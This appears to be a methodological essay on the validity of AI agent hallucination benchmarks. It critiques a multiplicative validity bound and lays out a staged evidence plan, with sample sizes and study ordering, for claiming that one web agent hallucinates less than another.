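Developers of hallucination benchmarks should test an agent that does nothing, one that always refuses, and one that scrolls up and down forever. The scrolling agent is a particular problem for a benchmark like MIRAGE-Bench, because a judge would probably mark many of its responses "incomplete" and few as hallucinations. Its hallucination rate could then be lower than that of every real agent.

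*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies, even though it excluded agent testing as too new. Developers can't follow all of them, but Kane's method helps them choose which to follow. A recommendation is worth following if ignoring it could make the claim false.

### Can validity be multiplied?

Caban proposes to summarise the whole argument in one number. An agent benchmark has three stages, in which developers generate tasks, simulate users and judge the results, and each stage gets a validity between 0 and 1. Total validity is then at most the product:

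V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the bound is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. So three stages that each look acceptable can together produce a poor test. Caban advises against relying on a benchmark for important decisions if the bound is 0.50 or less, and would redesign it at 0.30 or less.

The three factors measure different kinds of thing:

- V₁ is the overlap between the benchmark's mix of tasks and the ideal mix. If half of the test tasks involve pop-ups and only a tenth of the ideal ones do, V₁ is at most 0.6. Since nobody can observe the ideal mix, Caban suggests that experts rate 100 tasks and that V₁ be the proportion they consider valid. But that proportion measures the relevance of the tasks, not their coverage.
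- V₂ is the agreement between an agent's results with simulated users and with real ones, measured by an intraclass correlation on at least 50 tasks.
- V₃ is the agreement between the judge and an independent human standard, corrected for chance.

Multiplying the factors would give the exact correlation between the first and last stages if each factor were the correlation between the results of one stage and the next, and if the errors at each stage were unrelated to everything that came before. A product of 0.42 would then mean that the scores share 0.42², or 18%, of their variance with the construct, not 42%.

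Without the assumption about errors, the product says little. If two successive correlations are a and b, the overall correlation can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.75, the product is 0.60, but the true figure could be anything from 0.20 to almost 1. Errors can be related, as Caban discusses, when the same company's models write the tasks, simulate the users and judge the results. These models may share biases, and if they do, estimates of V₁, V₂ and V₃ from other benchmarks will be too high. Errors can also cancel, as when an overly helpful simulated user raises success rates and a strict judge lowers them.

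Caban's actual factors aren't correlations of this kind, so their product isn't a reliable upper limit either. For example, the main judge in MM-ToolSandBox had a kappa of 0.71 against the experts' verdicts. But if its error rates were the same for every agent, the reported rates would correlate perfectly with the true ones given enough runs, and the judge wouldn't limit the validity of a ranking.

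Caban calls the bound a heuristic for some of these reasons. It has no proof, it assumes that the stages fail independently, and it treats each factor as a ratio of signal to noise. Caban also tried to apply the bound to five benchmark configurations but couldn't calculate the total for any of them. Three benchmarks, covering four of the configurations, use a fixed rule as the judge, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. The other, WebArena, uses a language model to judge some answers, but nobody has published how well it agrees with people on that benchmark. The value of V₁ for τ-bench's retail tasks, 0.62, is 1 minus the do-nothing agent's 38%, but the 38% comes from the airline tasks.

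The model is a good reminder that weaknesses at different stages can accumulate, but the cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.30 have no clear meaning. A company needs to know whether an error at any stage is large enough to overturn its particular claim, and it doesn't need a single number for that.

### A complete argument for one comparison

Suppose a company wants to claim that agent A hallucinates less than agent B in web tasks, where each agent is a particular model in a particular scaffold. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for making such claims precise, in which one measures the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Using this template, the company might claim that, among the web tasks its staff gave to agents last quarter, A takes at least one action that contradicts its instructions, its history or the page in a smaller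 share of tasks than B does.

Because this claim concerns an observable frequency, the company doesn't have to show that hallucination is a single trait.

The evidence so far comes from a benchmark like MIRAGE-Bench, with 400 independent web snapshots and a judge model. Agent A hallucinated on 25% of the snapshots and agent B on 33%. A alone hallucinated on 6% of them, and B alone on 14%. A's hallucination rate is 8 percentage points lower than B's, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12 points.

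Both agents had the same snapshots and the same judge, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of faithful responses from either agent, and detects 90% of B's hallucinations but only 65% of A's, because A explains its actions more smoothly. The true rates are then (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05) for A and (0.33 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) for B. Both are about 33%, so the measured difference between the agents comes from the judge's errors.

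The table sets out the rest of the argument. It splits extrapolation into two inferences because the snapshots differ from real work in two ways. They contain a different mix of situations, and they stop after one action.

| Inference | Study | Sample | Result that supports it | Result that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: the judge's errors don't create A's lead | Two people label responses without knowing which agent wrote them | Both agents' responses to 200 of the snapshots | A also has the lower rate by human labels | The lead vanishes or reverses |
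| Generalisation: A would lead on other snapshots and in other runs | Another team writes new snapshots from the same blueprint, and each agent answers three times | 250 snapshots with no near-copies | A leads again, including with a second judge | B does at least as well |
| Extrapolation to the company's mix of situations | Staff classify risky moments in the company's logs and reweight the scores | 300 randomly chosen moments | A leads with the new weights | B leads with the new weights |
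| Extrapolation to live runs | Both agents carry out copies of real tasks on sites that the company can reset, and people label the runs | 300 tasks for each agent | A hallucinates in a smaller share of tasks | A's share is as high as B's or higher |
| Decision: the company should use A | Both agents propose actions on real cases while staff do the work, and auditors cost every error, refusal and delay | 1,000 cases | A's total cost is lower | Refusals or expensive errors cancel A's advantage |

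A study can also be inconclusive. If the interval for A's lead runs from −2 to 10 points, the company needs more data and shouldn't count the result for either side.

The sample sizes depend on how often the agents' results differ. If they differ as often as they did on the first 400 snapshots, about 240 new, independent snapshots would give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level. If the new snapshots came in groups of four near-copies whose results correlated at 0.8, the company would need about 830. Hallucinations may also be rarer on live tasks. If the true rates there were 4% and 6%, and the agents' results differed on 8% of tasks, the company would need roughly 1,600 tasks for each agent instead of 300.

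The live runs are the most likely to defeat the claim, because the snapshots don't show how often each agent reaches a risky moment. Suppose A hallucinates at 8% of risky moments and meets ten of them per task, while B hallucinates at 12% and meets five. If the moments are independent, A hallucinates at least once in 57% of tasks and B in only 47%, even though A is less likely to hallucinate at any given risky moment.

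Refusals come under the decision and not the earlier inferences, because an agent that turns down every task really does hallucinate less.

### The cheapest order for the studies

The company can stop as soon as one study defeats the argument, so the order affects the expected cost. Let study 1 cost c₁ and have a probability q₁ of defeating the argument, and likewise for study 2. If the probabilities are independent, running study 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average, and running study 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. Study 1 should go first when

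c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂

The same rule puts any number of studies in order. With some plausible guesses, it gives this list:

| Study | Cost | Chance of defeating the argument | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by the company's logs | £400 | 10% | £4,000 |
| Human labels for existing responses | £1,000 | 20% | £5,000 |
| Live runs | £8,000 | 40% | £20,000 |
| New snapshots | £3,000 | 10% | £30,000 |
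| Trial on real cases | £12,000 | 30% | £40,000 |

In this order the company would spend about £13,000 on average, compared with about £19,600 in the reverse order. If no study defeats the argument, it would spend £24,400 either way. The guesses don't have to be very accurate. For example, human labelling should come before the live runs unless its chance of defeating the argument is below 5%. The do-nothing, always-refusing and scrolling agents cost almost nothing to run, so the company should try them first.

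The live runs cost more than the new snapshots but come first, because if A wins them clearly, the company can skip the snapshots. It will already have observed what the benchmark was supposed to predict. New snapshots are worth paying for when somebody intends to use the benchmark again on agents that nobody has tested in live runs.
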